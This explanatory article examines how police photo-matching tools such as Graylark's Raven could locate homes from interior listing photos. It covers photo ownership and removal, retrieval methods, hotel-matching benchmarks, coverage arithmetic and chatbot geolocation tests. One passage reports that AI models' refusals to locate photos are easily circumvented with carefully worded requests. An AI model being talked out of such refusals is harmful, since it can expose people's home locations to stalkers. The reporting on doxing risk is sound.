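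On Airbnb, hosts supply the photos. Airbnb's *Terms of Service* (2026) list the number and quality of images among the factors that affect a listing's place in search results, so hosts have a reason to upload many good ones. Hosts must also keep their photos accurate and up to date. Under the US terms, Airbnb gets a perpetual licence to copy, change and distribute the photos to provide or promote its platform, so it can keep using them for those purposes after a host takes down the listing.

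Some hosts have a professional photo shoot through Airbnb, which uploads the photos. According to Airbnb's *Saving your professional photos*, hosts may keep copies for personal use but can't put them on another property or rental site. Hosts who take their own photos don't have this restriction, so the same living room may well appear on several booking sites.

A public Airbnb listing usually shows only an approximate location, and guests get the address once they book. A match with the listing alone might therefore only narrow the search to a few streets. Police could ask Airbnb for the address, since its terms allow it to act on requests from law enforcement. Because guests change every few days, police could also ask for booking records, which should show who reserved the place and when.

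### Why these photos suit matching

Listing photos are useful for image retrieval because photographers want to show buyers as much of the home as possible. The pictures are usually bright and sharp, and they tend to show most of a room. A typical social media photo of the same room might show a person's face, half a curtain and the edge of a cupboard. The software is more likely to find the part of the room in the query photo if the reference photos include a wide view.

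Listings also have far more photos than they used to. Medford remembers when the limit was nine pictures and a virtual tour. The standard package for a Medford listing now includes 40 still photos, drone footage, a video tour, a floor plan and a 3D tour that lets buyers look around each room. If a home last sold under the nine-picture limit, the collection may have no photos of its bedrooms.

Furniture is less useful for matching, because sellers take theirs with them and many listings show empty rooms or furniture that an agent brought in for the photos. A later photo of the same room may match the listing only in its fixed parts, such as the windows, floor, fireplace and fitted cupboards. Furniture is more useful in Airbnb photos, because the host's sofa and lamps normally stay between guests.

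### Which homes are covered

Coverage is probably best for homes that sold recently through an agent, since they have many photos and their rooms may not have changed much. The reference data probably has no photos of homes that passed from parent to child, sold privately to a neighbour, or have had the same owner since before online listings became common.

Coverage of rentals is more mixed. They are advertised often, which helps, but the landlord of a large block may photograph one show flat and use the pictures to let 50 others. The reference data would then include the building but lack photos of most of its flats.

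Renovation can make a home's old photos useless for matching, but when someone renovates a house to sell it, the next listing adds photos of the new interior.

Sellers can also keep a home off public websites. The National Association of Realtors changed its model rules for 2026 to set out two options. An "office exclusive" listing is filed with the MLS but not shared with its other members. A "delayed marketing" listing goes to members immediately but stays off public sites for a period that each MLS chooses, which may be zero days. An office exclusive could keep a home's photos out of a public collection permanently, while delayed marketing mostly just delays them. In both cases the seller decides, although the buyer is the one who will live in the home.

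There is no known reliable figure for the share of US homes with interior photos online, and Graylark has not published one for any city. Counting listings wouldn't give the share, because some homes have been listed five times and others never, and a listing may include only a photo of the front door. The share affects Raven's accuracy as well as how many homes it can find, because a search for a home outside the collection can still return a lookalike.

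Coverage also varies by location. The national rules leave many decisions to each MLS, so they don't show how many interior photos of homes in Los Angeles or Miami-Dade are available, or how long the local services let public sites display them.

### Who controls the photos

The photographer normally owns the copyright in a listing photo at first, unless a contract or employment gives it to someone else. Under National Association of Realtors policy, the seller's broker should own the photos or have authority to license them before submitting them to a multiple listing service (MLS). The MLS can demand a licence to store and distribute the photos, but not ownership. EBRD's *Ownership of MLS Compilations and Copyrights*, which sets out one MLS's rules, requires anyone who submits a photo to guarantee that they have the necessary rights.

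Real estate professionals don't always understand this arrangement. In a 2018 Inman article by Patrick Kearns, the broker Teresa Boardman said that sold-listing photos become the property of the MLS. Some services may act as if they own the photos, but the national policy doesn't allow them to require a transfer of ownership as a condition of membership.

Portals display listing photos that others supply. In 2017 Zillow threatened legal action against Kate Wagner, whose blog McMansion Hell used photos from the site to make fun of ugly mansions. Zillow later said it had acted to protect the agents and brokers "who entrust us to display photos of their clients' homes", Roberts (2017) reported in Fortune.

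None of these arrangements gives the current resident any rights in the photos. A homeowner who took the pictures may own the copyright, and so may an Airbnb host, but a tenant or later buyer almost certainly doesn't.

Under the national policy, an MLS that wants to use listings for something unrelated to its normal purpose needs its brokers' consent, but it may presume that consent if it gives them adequate notice and a chance to refuse. An MLS might be able to license interior photos to a company like Graylark for police searches if its brokers didn't respond to the notice. The policy doesn't require the MLS to ask the seller or the home's current occupants. There is no public evidence that any MLS has done this, and a broker whose licence from the photographer covered only advertising might have no right to agree.

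### What an owner can remove and a tenant cannot

New owners who verify that a home is theirs can delete its photos from Zillow, and Homebuying.realtor says this also removes them from Trulia. Redfin's *Removing Photos on a Sold Home* describes a similar option to hide old listing photos, after which the page shows a Google Street View image of the house. Owners can separately ask Google to blur that image.

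The best time to get listing photos removed is before the sale closes. SFAR's *My clients don't want their property photos showing up after close* (2023) says agents can label each photo as private once the home is off the market, which signals other sites to remove it. Homebuying.realtor suggests that buyers make removal a condition of their offer. After closing, the seller's agent has no obligation to help, though many will if the new owner asks politely.

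Others refuse to remove photos. Kearns's article describes a Chicago homeowner named Deborah who unsuccessfully asked the seller's agent to take down old photos of her new home. She wanted something like the national Do Not Call list, which lets people opt out of sales calls. Agents who read about her case disagreed about removing photos. One thought the new owners should probably decide, while another would remove photos for the seller but not for the next owner. A third said removing them should be illegal because appraisers need them.

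Tenants have a harder time getting photos removed because the portals tie removal to ownership. Zillow has said that only the verified owner or the current listing agent can remove photos from a home's page. Realtor.com asks for a document with the person's name and the address, such as a deed or a recent tax bill. It does not accept utility bills, according to SmartMLS's *Remove photos from Realtor.com*, and tenants often have no other such document besides a lease. They can ask the landlord to make the request, but a landlord who expects to advertise the flat again has a reason to leave the photos up.

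Landlords advertise some rented flats repeatedly, so these flats may be among the homes with the most photos in the reference data, yet their tenants have the least power to remove the photos.

In Medford's article, Steve Pierce, a real estate agent and lawyer, responds to privacy complaints by arguing that old listing photos don't show the buyer's belongings, because somebody else owned the home at the time. He adds that anyone can see the layout in drawings at the local building department. This is a reasonable reply to concerns about burglars studying the floor plan, but it doesn't address photo matching. A person needs the address to look up building records, whereas matching can find the address from a photo of the interior. The fixed parts of the room may be enough for a match even after the previous owner's belongings are gone.

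Medford also mentions a call from a husband whose wife's stalker had described details of the inside of their home. The stalker seemingly already knew where she lived, but the call shows that some residents want the pictures removed for reasons that have little to do with thieves.

Even an owner who removes their photos from every portal can't delete copies that others have already made. Berkshire Realtors urges agents not to delete photos from the MLS because the websites have already saved them to their own databases. A private collection is even harder to deal with, because an owner can't see whether their home is in it and has no page where they can claim it.

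### Site terms and copyright

The main sites forbid automated copying. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Automated Data Collection and Scraping*, a record of Zillow's terms as of May 2026, quotes a ban on using "any robot, spider, scraper" or other automated means to access the company's services. Airbnb's terms also ban bots, crawlers and scrapers, and allow people to use the site's content only as far as they need to as a guest or host.

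Under the MLS rules, brokers may use the listings in their website feeds only for display and can't give any part of the database to others. An older policy, in a document on the Justice Department's website, also required brokers who ran online search services for registered customers to make reasonable efforts to prevent scraping.

These rules are partly contractual, and a site may struggle to enforce them against an outsider. EFF, the digital rights group, sided with Wagner in the McMansion Hell dispute. It argued that Zillow's terms did not apply to her and were unenforceable anyway, and that courts had repeatedly refused to treat a breach of website terms as a violation of the federal anti-hacking law. But Wagner was one blogger joking about individual pictures, so her dispute is little guide to how a court would treat a company that copied millions of photos to sell a search service.

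Copyright is a separate restriction because it can apply to someone who never agreed to any terms. A photo's copyright owner can object to unauthorised copying wherever the copy came from. A company that copied listing photos to make them searchable might argue that this was fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

Any copyright claim would belong to the owner of the photo. Residents can't use copyright to object to a picture of their bedroom that somebody else took, however much it might harm them. If the owner permits the use, there is no infringement.

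### CoStar's suit against Zillow

The largest current dispute over listing photos is between the property companies CoStar and Zillow. CoStar, which owns Apartments.com and Homes.com, sued in July 2025 over around 47,000 photos. It raised the number to around 53,000 in an amended complaint on 27 March 2026, according to Real Estate News' *CoStar claims Zillow is still using over 50K copyrighted photos* (2026). Most of the case concerns rental listings for blocks of flats on Zillow and two sites it owns, Trulia and HotPads.

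CoStar says Zillow began taking down some of the photos in September 2025 but then republished many of them. It also says the same photos reached Redfin and Realtor.com because Zillow supplies those sites with rental listings. CoStar wants damages and the permanent removal of its images from Zillow's systems. Zillow says a takedown notice would have settled the matter without a lawsuit. It also argues that CoStar hasn't shown that Zillow had a practical way to tell which images were CoStar's.

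CoStar filed the suit in New York. Bloomberg Law's *CoStar Agrees to Shift Copyright Suit to Zillow’s Seattle Home* (2025) reported that the case moved to Washington state in December 2025 after CoStar chose not to oppose Zillow's request. In the latest step on record, on 11 May 2026, Zillow asked a federal judge in Seattle to dismiss the case, arguing that its automated handling of user-uploaded photos is not infringement, according to Law360's *CoStar Group Inc et al v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2026). No ruling on that request has been found.

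The case is evidence that listing photos are hard to control. CoStar has lawyers, a clear commercial interest and a list of the images it says it owns, yet by its own account it couldn't get them all taken down in eight months. A tenant who wants one picture of a bathroom removed has far fewer resources.

A victory for CoStar wouldn't help that tenant much either. It might make unlicensed copying riskier for everyone, including companies that build photo-matching tools. But the people living in the flats aren't parties to the case, and CoStar could still license the same pictures to those companies.

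### Where Graylark's photos came from

Graylark has not publicly explained how it obtained the listing photos that Raven uses for comparison. Heinen came closest in the August 2025 interview with Silverman, who asked about topics including indoor photos and privacy. In a passage that 404 Media quoted, Heinen said the company had used "partnerships, purchasing data etcetera" to license geotagged data that "isn't really privacy problematic". Heinen did not name a supplier or mention homes in that answer.

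Heinen was also talking about training data, the images a model learns from to recognize what places look like. A company could license its training images and get its reference photos another way.

Bee Maps names three sources of Graylark's images, none of them a property site: its own Hivemapper network of street cameras, the photo-sharing site Flickr and the street-image collection Mapillary. Bee Maps also says that some other sources were too expensive or had licences that made them impractical for training AI, so Graylark at least considered licence terms when it chose its early data. This is slight evidence that Graylark would do the same with listing photos, and it comes from Bee Maps, a business partner.

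Graylark's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which took effect on 26 April, describes the reference photos only as "extensive databases of geotagged images". Graylark deletes customers' uploaded photos seven days after a quick search or, if they are kept with a case file, 30 days after the user deletes them. It says it doesn't use these uploads for AI training or for anything beyond the service the customer requested, so a detective's query photo should not end up among the reference photos.

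The policy makes customers responsible for ensuring their uploads don't infringe anyone's copyright or privacy, but it contains no similar commitment about Graylark's own collection. It also describes no way for residents to find out whether their home is in the collection or to have it removed. The policy covers people who use Graylark's websites and software, and most people whose homes might be among the reference photos have never used either.

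Graylark may have bought the photos from an MLS, a broker, a landlord or a data company, or it may have copied them from public pages. It is unclear whether Zillow or Airbnb has licensed photos to Graylark or objected to Raven. Their general terms would forbid automated copying without permission, but that doesn't show that Graylark copied anything. A police department could ask to see Graylark's photo licences before buying access.

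## How a room is matched to a stored photo, and how well it works in tests

A collection of listing photos helps a detective only if software can find the one that shows the same room as the query photo. The two photos will almost never be identical, because they were taken on different days, from different corners and with different cameras, and someone may have moved the bed. Comparing them pixel by pixel would fail even if they showed the same wall.

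Researchers have published a standard solution to this problem and tested it mostly on hotel rooms. Raven's method for matching rooms is not known to be public. It probably works in a similar way, because Graylark has said that Superbolt, its street-matching product, compares embeddings, as the standard method does. None of the published tests used Raven, so its accuracy could be better or worse than the published results.

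### From a photo to a list of numbers

In image retrieval, a neural network turns each photo into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers train the network so that photos of the same place get similar embeddings. The operator runs every reference photo through the network once and stores the embeddings. For each query photo, the software computes an embedding, compares it with all the stored ones and ranks the reference photos by similarity.

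The usual measure is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and depends only on the angle between two arrows. For a query list q and a reference list r:

cosine similarity = (q · r) / (‖q‖ × ‖r‖)

The software calculates the top of the fraction by multiplying each number in q by the number in the same position in r and adding the results. The bottom is the two arrows' lengths multiplied together. An arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The fraction equals 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

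For example, if the query photo's list is (3, 4), a reference photo with the list (4, 3) scores 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96, which means it is very similar. A reference photo with (4, −3) scores 0. One with (6, 8) scores 1, even though its numbers are twice as large, because the score depends only on direction. Real lists are much longer, often with hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

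The chance that two photos show the same room depends on both their similarity score and how many other rooms would score as highly. A plain white bedroom may closely resemble thousands of others, so a score of 0.96 doesn't mean a 96 percent chance that the photos show the same room.

### TraffickCam and the hotel problem

Most of the research is about hotels because traffickers often photograph their victims in hotel rooms. Travellers can use a phone app called TraffickCam to photograph the rooms they stay in. Investigators can then use a photo to search a database of these pictures and others from travel sites such as Expedia and TripAdvisor (Stylianou, Brachman and colleagues, *Design and Evaluation of Camera-Centric Mobile Crowdsourcing Applications*, 2024).

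In another test, 100 people each tried one of three versions of the app in a hotel room. Those who had to mark where each object was took 9.67 photos on average, compared with 7.44 for those who only had to take pictures, so the extra work didn't discourage them. These labels would let an investigator search for one unusual lamp and ignore the rest of the room. The volunteers know what their photos are for, unlike most people who let an agent photograph their house for a sale.

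Kamath and colleagues, who work on the same project, warn that police could use the same models to target sex workers or to find undocumented immigrants photographed in hotels. To limit misuse, they made the search tools available only to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation whose cases all involve minors, and added monitoring for unusual searches and shared passwords. They have released only small parts of the data, to make it harder for others to build a similar system.

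### Hotels-50K

*Hotels-50K* (Stylianou, Xuan and colleagues, 2019) was the first large public test, with 1,027,871 photos from 50,000 hotels. Most came from travel websites, which supplied an average of 19.5 per hotel. Only 13,900 of the hotels also had photos from TraffickCam users.

The researchers took a network that could recognise everyday objects and trained it further on photos of hotel rooms. They trained it on groups of three photos, two from one hotel and one from another, and adjusted the network whenever it didn't score the matching pair as more similar than the mismatched pair by a set margin. They also rotated, cropped and recoloured the training photos and covered parts of them, so that the network would rely less on the angle or the lighting. The finished network turned each photo into a list of 256 numbers.

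The researchers tested the system on 17,954 TraffickCam photos from 5,000 of the hotels. No app user had photos in both the training and the test set, because two pictures of one room from the same phone would have been too easy to match. Investigators usually blank out the victim before searching, so the researchers also covered parts of the test photos with human silhouettes of different sizes, up to 85 percent of the photo's height.

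| Masked area | Right hotel first | In the top 10 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | 17.6% | 34.8% |
| Low | 7.1% | 16.4% | 33.1% |
| Medium | 5.9% | 14.1% | 29.9% |
| High | 4.2% | 10.5% | 24.0% |

According to the researchers, the medium masks are about the size of those in real cases, so the most realistic top-1 accuracy, or how often the first hotel on the list is the right one, is 5.9 percent. A random guess among 50,000 hotels would be right 0.002 percent of the time. A list of 100 photos includes the right hotel three times in ten, which could be a good start for someone with time to look through it.

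The network was much better at naming the hotel chain than the exact hotel. Its first guess at the chain was correct for 42.5 percent of the photos, so many of its wrong answers were reasonable, such as another hotel with the same headboards.

Training on hotel rooms greatly improved accuracy. Without it, a general object-recognition network ranked the right hotel first for only 0.8 percent of the unmasked photos, and a network trained to recognise types of scene did so for 0.2 percent.

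When Stylianou and colleagues trained only on photos from travel websites, without the travellers' own, top-1 accuracy on unmasked photos fell from 8.1 to 4.7 percent. The professional photos showed bright, tidy rooms, while the test photos had luggage, clutter and poor light. A system for homes that had only listing photos would have the same weakness with dim phone snapshots, unless its developers found ordinary photos to train it on.

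### Later hotel tests

Scores rose quickly after 2019, partly because methods improved and partly because the tests changed. The 2021 competition run by Kamath and colleagues covered 7,770 hotels and used only TraffickCam photos. Three networks trained to compare photos ranked the right hotel first 12.2 to 36.0 percent of the time. A fourth, trained as a classifier, reached 49.3 percent.

A classifier has one output for every possible answer, here one per hotel, so developers have to extend and retrain the network to add a hotel. Kamath and colleagues conclude that this is impractical for the more than half a million hotels in the world, and it would be no easier for a city where new homes go on the market every day. With retrieval, the operator can add a home by storing a few more lists of numbers.

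In these tests, developers had trained the networks on other photos of the same hotels that appeared in the test. Feizi, Casanova and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Hotels-50K and Hotel-ID*, considered this unrealistic, partly because traffickers were moving to Airbnbs and other places that no training set would include. They rearranged the photos to test networks on three groups of hotels: those in the training data, new hotels from chains in the training data, and hotels from chains that were not in it.

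One measure was AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random pair of photos from the same hotel than to a random pair from two different hotels. Random guessing would score 50 percent. The best method on this measure scored 96.1 percent on familiar hotels, 94.3 percent on new hotels from familiar chains and 89.0 percent on unfamiliar chains. The networks had evidently learned something general about comparing rooms, but they were less reliable when the décor was unfamiliar.

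Top-1 accuracy, by contrast, was higher on new hotels than on familiar ones. The method that did best on familiar hotels ranked the right one first 42.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for new hotels from familiar chains and 67.9 percent for hotels from unfamiliar chains. Feizi and colleagues attribute this to how they divided the photos. The familiar group had 11,532 hotels, averaging between four and five photos each. The group from unfamiliar chains had only 1,365 hotels with about 26 photos each, so there were fewer wrong hotels to choose from and many more photos of the right one.

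A 2023 study by Bhavanasi and Stylianou, summarised by Aftab and colleagues, reported still higher accuracy. It used separate models for different types of object and combined their results. Out of 3,110 hotels, this method ranked the right one first nearly 80 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a conventional model that used the full image.

Methods have improved since then, and general-purpose models can now search as well as compare. For example, *Neos* (2026) includes a case in which a model named a Los Angeles hotel from photos of a room. The old scores therefore don't show what the best methods can do in 2026.

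### Why the scores are not comparable

The tests measured different things, so the 8 percent accuracy reported in 2019 can't be directly compared with the 96 percent that Aftab and colleagues reported in their December 2025 study of electrical sockets.

| Test | What counts as right | Possible answers | Right first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylianou and colleagues, 2019 | The hotel | 50,000 hotels | 8.1% |
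| Kamath and colleagues, 2021 | The hotel | 7,770 hotels | 12.2–49.3% |
| Feizi and colleagues, 2022, unfamiliar chains | The hotel | 1,365 hotels | up to 67.9% |
| Bhavanasi and Stylianou, 2023 | The hotel | 3,110 hotels | nearly 80% |
| Aftab and colleagues, 2025 | A country that uses the socket type | 12 groups of socket types | 96.3% of confident answers |

The success rate rose from 8 percent in the 2019 study to 80 percent in the 2023 study, but the 2023 study used about one-sixteenth as many hotels. Its object-based method clearly explains only the part of the rise from 60 to 80 percent, because a conventional model scored 60 percent on the same photos.

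The 2019 test kept each app user's photos together so that nobody's photos were in both the training and test sets. Feizi and colleagues merged those two sets and divided the photos again by hotel, so a query photo in their test could apparently match another photo of the same room by the same guest. That is much easier than matching a stranger's photo of a different room in the same hotel.

The socket study differs most because it doesn't involve finding a building. Its 96.3 percent figure covers only the software's most confident answers. When the researchers accepted every answer, 83.1 percent were consistent with the country.

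All the hotel tests were also easier than police work because the right hotel was always among the reference photos. Even the "unseen" hotels of 2022 were left out only of the network's training, and the collection it searched included other photos of them. None of the tests measured what the software does when the right hotel is missing from the collection.

### Why homes may be easier

In a hotel test, the software usually has to recognise a hotel from a photo of one room using stored photos of its other rooms, which may have little in common with it beyond the carpet. By contrast, if a home is in a collection of listing photos, there is a good chance that the collection includes the room in the query photo.

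A room's window, fireplace and door don't move relative to one another, so software can then check their positions with the same method that works for outdoor scenes.

*AirRoom* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published test of matching a photo to a stored room. Its program first uses cosine similarity to pick the five stored rooms that look most like the query photo as a whole. It then finds the individual objects in each picture, compares them both alone and together with their neighbours, and keeps the two best matches. Finally, it counts the small details, such as the handles on a dresser, that match between the query photo and each of the two rooms, and chooses the room with more matches.

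Working in stages saves time. In the researchers' measurements, ranking the rooms took about a tenth of a millisecond, while counting matching details took nearly 90 milliseconds, which is too slow to do for every photo in a large collection. But if the right room isn't among the first five in the ranking, the later stages can't find it.

On two sets of 105 rooms each, the program chose the right room about 94 percent of the time, with one reference photo per room. When the researchers combined all four sets, 274 rooms in total, it was right 91.9 percent of the time. AnyLoc, the whole-picture method used in the program's first stage, was right 88.3 percent of the time on its own, so the later stages added only 3.6 percentage points.

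These results are impressive, but the test was easier than a real case. The researchers made the photos by moving a virtual camera through 3D models of real interiors, so the query and reference photos showed each room at the same moment, with nothing moved. They also removed pictures that showed only a wall or a floor, which are common in real cases. The test set was small, with 274 rooms, about as many as in a few dozen houses.

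Yao and colleagues also tested the program on two existing image collections that suited the task less well. Accuracy was 76.2 percent on Structured3D, a set of realistic computer-generated rooms, and 16.8 percent on InLoc. InLoc divides buildings into areas instead of rooms, and some of its pictures show just corridors and corners, so the program wouldn't necessarily fail as often in real bedrooms. But Yao and colleagues describe InLoc as the more realistic setting, and the low score shows how much the program depends on photos with something distinctive in them.

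One study used photos of actual homes, but it can't settle the question. In *Identification of the Breach of Short-term Rental Regulations*, Liu, Arnedillo-Sánchez and Chen (2022) wanted to find landlords in Ireland who were letting several homes on Airbnb without permission. Their software compared the indoor photos in different advertisements to avoid counting a home twice if its owner had advertised it twice. It treated two advertisements as showing the same home if two photos in one were more than 95 percent similar to photos in the other, or if one pair scored 100 percent.

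The software flagged 845 of 1,713 rentals as possible breaches, based on the photos and other checks. Nobody could say how many were correct, because Airbnb doesn't publish the exact locations of homes, and the researchers advise readers to be sceptical of the results. The researchers also chose their thresholds rather than measuring them, and two white bathrooms from the same builder might well pass the 95 percent threshold.

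### Why homes may be harder

Miami-Dade has about 2.8 million people and so probably around a million homes, while Kamath and colleagues put the number of hotels worldwide at a little over half that. Most homes also have several rooms that someone might photograph.

Searching a larger collection of homes turns up more lookalikes. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that any given home has a one in 100,000 chance of resembling the query photo closely enough to be mistaken for the right one. Only about one search in 100 would turn up such a lookalike in a collection of 1,000 homes, but a search of a million homes would turn up ten on average. The right home might still rank above all ten, though a blurred or badly lit query photo would make that less likely.

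A larger collection of stored photos is more likely to include the right home, but it also includes more homes that could be mistaken for it. Searching only one neighbourhood reduces the number of lookalikes, but this helps only if the investigator has a sound reason for choosing that neighbourhood.

Identical flats are the extreme case. Their photos may differ only in the view from the window, and even a better network couldn't tell them apart if the photos showed no difference. Floor plans might separate some of them. *Deep Multi-Modal Image Correspondence Learning* (2016) describes a network that matches photos of flats to floor plans and can often find the right room on the plan. Floor plans wouldn't help if the flats also share a layout, as those stacked above one another usually do.

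Another problem is that listing photos may be years old, and AirRoom's tests had no moved furniture. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VideoReloc*, measured the effect of such changes in a simulated flat. They made five versions of it, each with around 70 objects moved by more than ten centimetres and a few others added or removed. Three established methods that rely on a room's appearance succeeded in 75 to 78 percent of video frames when the flat was unchanged, but in 43 or 44 percent after the rearrangement.

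The same methods also lost 6 to 18 percentage points when the researchers switched the lighting from daylight to a pair of night lamps.

Unlike Raven, the software in that study already knew which flat it was in and had to work out the camera's position to within a metre and its direction to within ten degrees. Software may be able to recognise a flat even when it can't work out the camera's exact position, so a tool like Raven might lose less accuracy. But the simulated flat kept its walls and floors, which may change in a real home. The experiment is good evidence that moved furniture hurts methods based on appearance, but not of how much it would hurt a search of listing photos.

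Li and colleagues also found that more views help. They used real rooms that other researchers had scanned again weeks later, after furniture and lighting had changed. Two of the methods succeeded in fewer than half of the frames when each frame was treated separately. Combining the frames of a short clip raised success to 80 percent for one method and 86 percent for the other. The camera also recorded distances, which an ordinary social media video doesn't. Still, six photos of a home would probably give a more reliable match than one, especially if they show different rooms and all match the same address.

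### What coverage does to a match

Even a very good matching program can produce mostly wrong addresses if the collection lacks most of the homes investigators are looking for. The following example shows why, using invented figures rather than measurements of Raven.

Suppose police run 1,000 searches, each for a different home. When the home is in the collection, the software returns the right home 80 percent of the time, a wrong one 10 percent of the time and no match 10 percent of the time. When the home is not in the collection, the software returns a wrong home 10 percent of the time and no match 90 percent of the time.

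| | 40% coverage | 10% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Homes in the collection | 400 | 100 |
| Right matches | 320 | 80 |
| Wrong matches for homes in the collection | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong matches for homes not in it | 60 | 90 |
| All matches | 420 | 180 |
| Share of matches that are right | 76% | 44% |

The software performs equally well in both columns, but the share of returned addresses that are right depends on coverage. About three in four are right at 40 percent coverage, while most are wrong at 10 percent. If c is the coverage, the share of matches that are right is 0.8c / (0.8c + 0.1), which drops below half when coverage is under 12.5 percent.

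The same formula gives 89 percent when every home is in the collection. A seller or police department that tried the tool only on homes with known listings would get that figure without cheating, but the results in real cases could then surprise officers.

The share of matches that are right depends on how often the home in the query photo is in the collection, which can be much less often than the collection's coverage of local homes suggests. Suppose a county's collection covers 40 percent of its homes, but half of the photos that detectives search come from outside the county. Only 20 percent of the searched photos then show a home in the collection, and 62 percent of matches are right instead of 76 percent. Miami-Dade's online child abuse cases may well include many photos from outside the county.

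The example also depends on the software sometimes returning no answer. If it always gave its best guess, only 32 percent of its answers would be right at 40 percent coverage, and 8 percent at 10 percent coverage.

An operator can reduce the number of wrong addresses by requiring a higher similarity score, as Aftab and colleagues did with their sockets. Suppose a stricter setting lowers the share of homes in the collection that are matched correctly from 80 to 60 percent, and the share of all homes that are matched wrongly from 10 to 2 percent. If the collection covers 10 percent of homes, three-quarters of the addresses returned would then be right, but police would miss 20 of every 80 homes the looser setting would have found. In a search for a kidnapped child, they might prefer the looser setting and check every address, whereas in a burglary case the stricter one would spare many innocent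 households a visit.

The two numbers most needed for this calculation, Raven's coverage and how often it returns an address for a home it has no stored photos of, are unpublished. A police department could measure the second if Graylark told it which homes were missing. The department would run searches with photos of a few hundred of those homes, taken with the residents' permission, and count how many returned a wrong address.

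## What general-purpose AI models can infer from a photo

Restricting Raven to police keeps its stored photos away from the public, but anyone can ask a chatbot where a photo was taken. ChatGPT, Gemini and similar products are often good at guessing locations from pictures, even though nobody built them for that purpose.

A chatbot normally infers the location from clues in the photo instead of searching stored photos. It can therefore guess where a home is even if no estate agent has ever photographed it, but it will rarely identify the address.

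Limiting Raven to police therefore does more to prevent exact matches than rough estimates. The same is true of the closure of GeoSpy's free site, whose users could switch to a chatbot. A rough estimate is less dangerous than an address, but it may be enough for a stalker who already knows something about the victim's life.

### DoxBench

In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how much AI models could help with doxing, which means exposing someone's private details, such as a home address. They built DoxBench, a set of 500 iPhone photos taken in six parts of California, including Los Angeles, and staged more than 100 scenes to imitate the selfies and snapshots that people post online. They compared 13 models with 268 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. These people could search the internet but had less than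 six months' experience of locating photos.

A guess counted as precise if it fell within 564 metres of the right place. That distance comes from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which defines "precise geolocation" as data from a device that can place someone within a radius of 1,850 feet, and treats it as sensitive personal information. A circle of that size covers about one square kilometre, which in a city can easily contain a thousand homes.

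Luo and colleagues say their results show that models can enable violations of the act. This claim goes beyond their numbers, because they describe the legal category as covering data derived from a device, and it isn't clear that a chatbot's guess from a picture qualifies. The threshold is still a reasonable measure of distance.

| | Photos with a usable answer | Within 564 m, one guess | Within 564 m, three guesses |
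|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99.10% | 6.01% | – |
| GPT-5 | 78.41% | 17.40% | 22.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.53% | 19.73% | 21.97% |
| GPT-4o | 12.95% | 6.03% | 7.14% |
| Average of seven reasoning models | 55.63% | 11.61% | 14.95% |

Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, did on average about twice as well as the people, and the best did more than three times as well. GPT-5's median error was still 4.35 kilometres, so its typical answer was in roughly the right part of a city but much too far off to identify the house.

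The average also understates what some of the models could do, because a photo without a usable answer counted as a miss. GPT-4o gave an address for only about one photo in eight, but roughly half of those addresses were within 564 metres. When the researchers changed the prompt, it answered 73.8 percent of the photos it had left unanswered, but placed only 11.6 percent of them within that distance.

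AI companies train some models to refuse such requests, but the refusals are easy to get around. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, found that carefully worded requests could get the models to answer every time. Someone who is refused can also try another company's model.

Accuracy was 11.1 percentage points lower for photos of a home and its immediate surroundings than for photos of people in public places, and a further 2.8 points lower if the photo of the home also showed a person. The home photos showed places such as porches and front gardens. The researchers deliberately left out the insides of private homes.

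### The 525-photo study and newer models

DoxBench covers one state, but the 525 photos in the study Shi and colleagues published in October 2026 came from around the world. Of those photos, 150 showed residential scenes.

Gemini 3 Flash's score of 25.71 percent within a kilometre depended on web search and detailed instructions that the researchers wrote. GPT-5-mini scored 16.95 percent with the same help, but only 7.62 percent when they simply asked it for the location, so a casual user would probably get worse results than the best scores. Running all 525 photos through Gemini with the detailed method cost $95.38, or about 18 cents each, less than the 25 cents that Miami-Dade's sheriff paid for each extra GeoSpy search.

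Gemini's median error was 9.24 kilometres, but its average error was 521 kilometres because a few answers were far off. A user who doesn't know the right location may struggle to tell whether an answer is close or far off. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos*, one wrong conclusion often led a model into further errors, so an explanation with many steps isn't necessarily better evidence than a short one. The models in that experiment were also worse at dating photos than locating them, which matters to police who need to know who was in a room on a particular day.

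Web search seems to help AI models locate a photo when it contains something specific to look up. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models and found that search improved scores by an average of 6.5 percent on photos with enough detail to identify a street or town. Search often didn't help on a separate task, in which models chose the right country from four options, and GPT-4o's score fell by 13.2 percent.

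A separate paper also called *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports later tests that included stronger models. The tests used photos from 108 countries and left out those dominated by famous landmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the right city for 51.3 percent of the photos, only slightly more than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro at 48.3 percent, and GPT-5.4 did so for 39.5 percent. Naming a city is much easier than getting within a kilometre, and these figures can't be compared directly with the ones above.

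Google and OpenAI have released newer models since these tests, so the current models would probably score at least as high.

### Chatbots against specialised tools

The evidence no longer supports Daniel Heinen's suggestion, made by comparing chatbots to a chainsaw, that a purpose-built tool would be far better at estimating roughly where a photo was taken. Wu and colleagues ran GeoSeer, the commercial product that competes with Raven, on one of their photo collections, and it named the right city 30.7 percent of the time. On the same collection, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30.9 percent, and GeoCLIP, a research model that compares a photo with a stored list of places, scored 12.1 percent.

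Journalists found something similar in 500 tests that the investigative group Bellingcat ran in June 2025, described in the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. ChatGPT's o4-mini-high, a general-purpose model, did best. Google Lens, which retrieves similar pictures from the public web alone, still beat most of the other models.

None of these tests included Raven, and none measured how often a tool found the right address. A chatbot that matches a specialised product at naming cities may still be very bad at identifying one flat out of a million.

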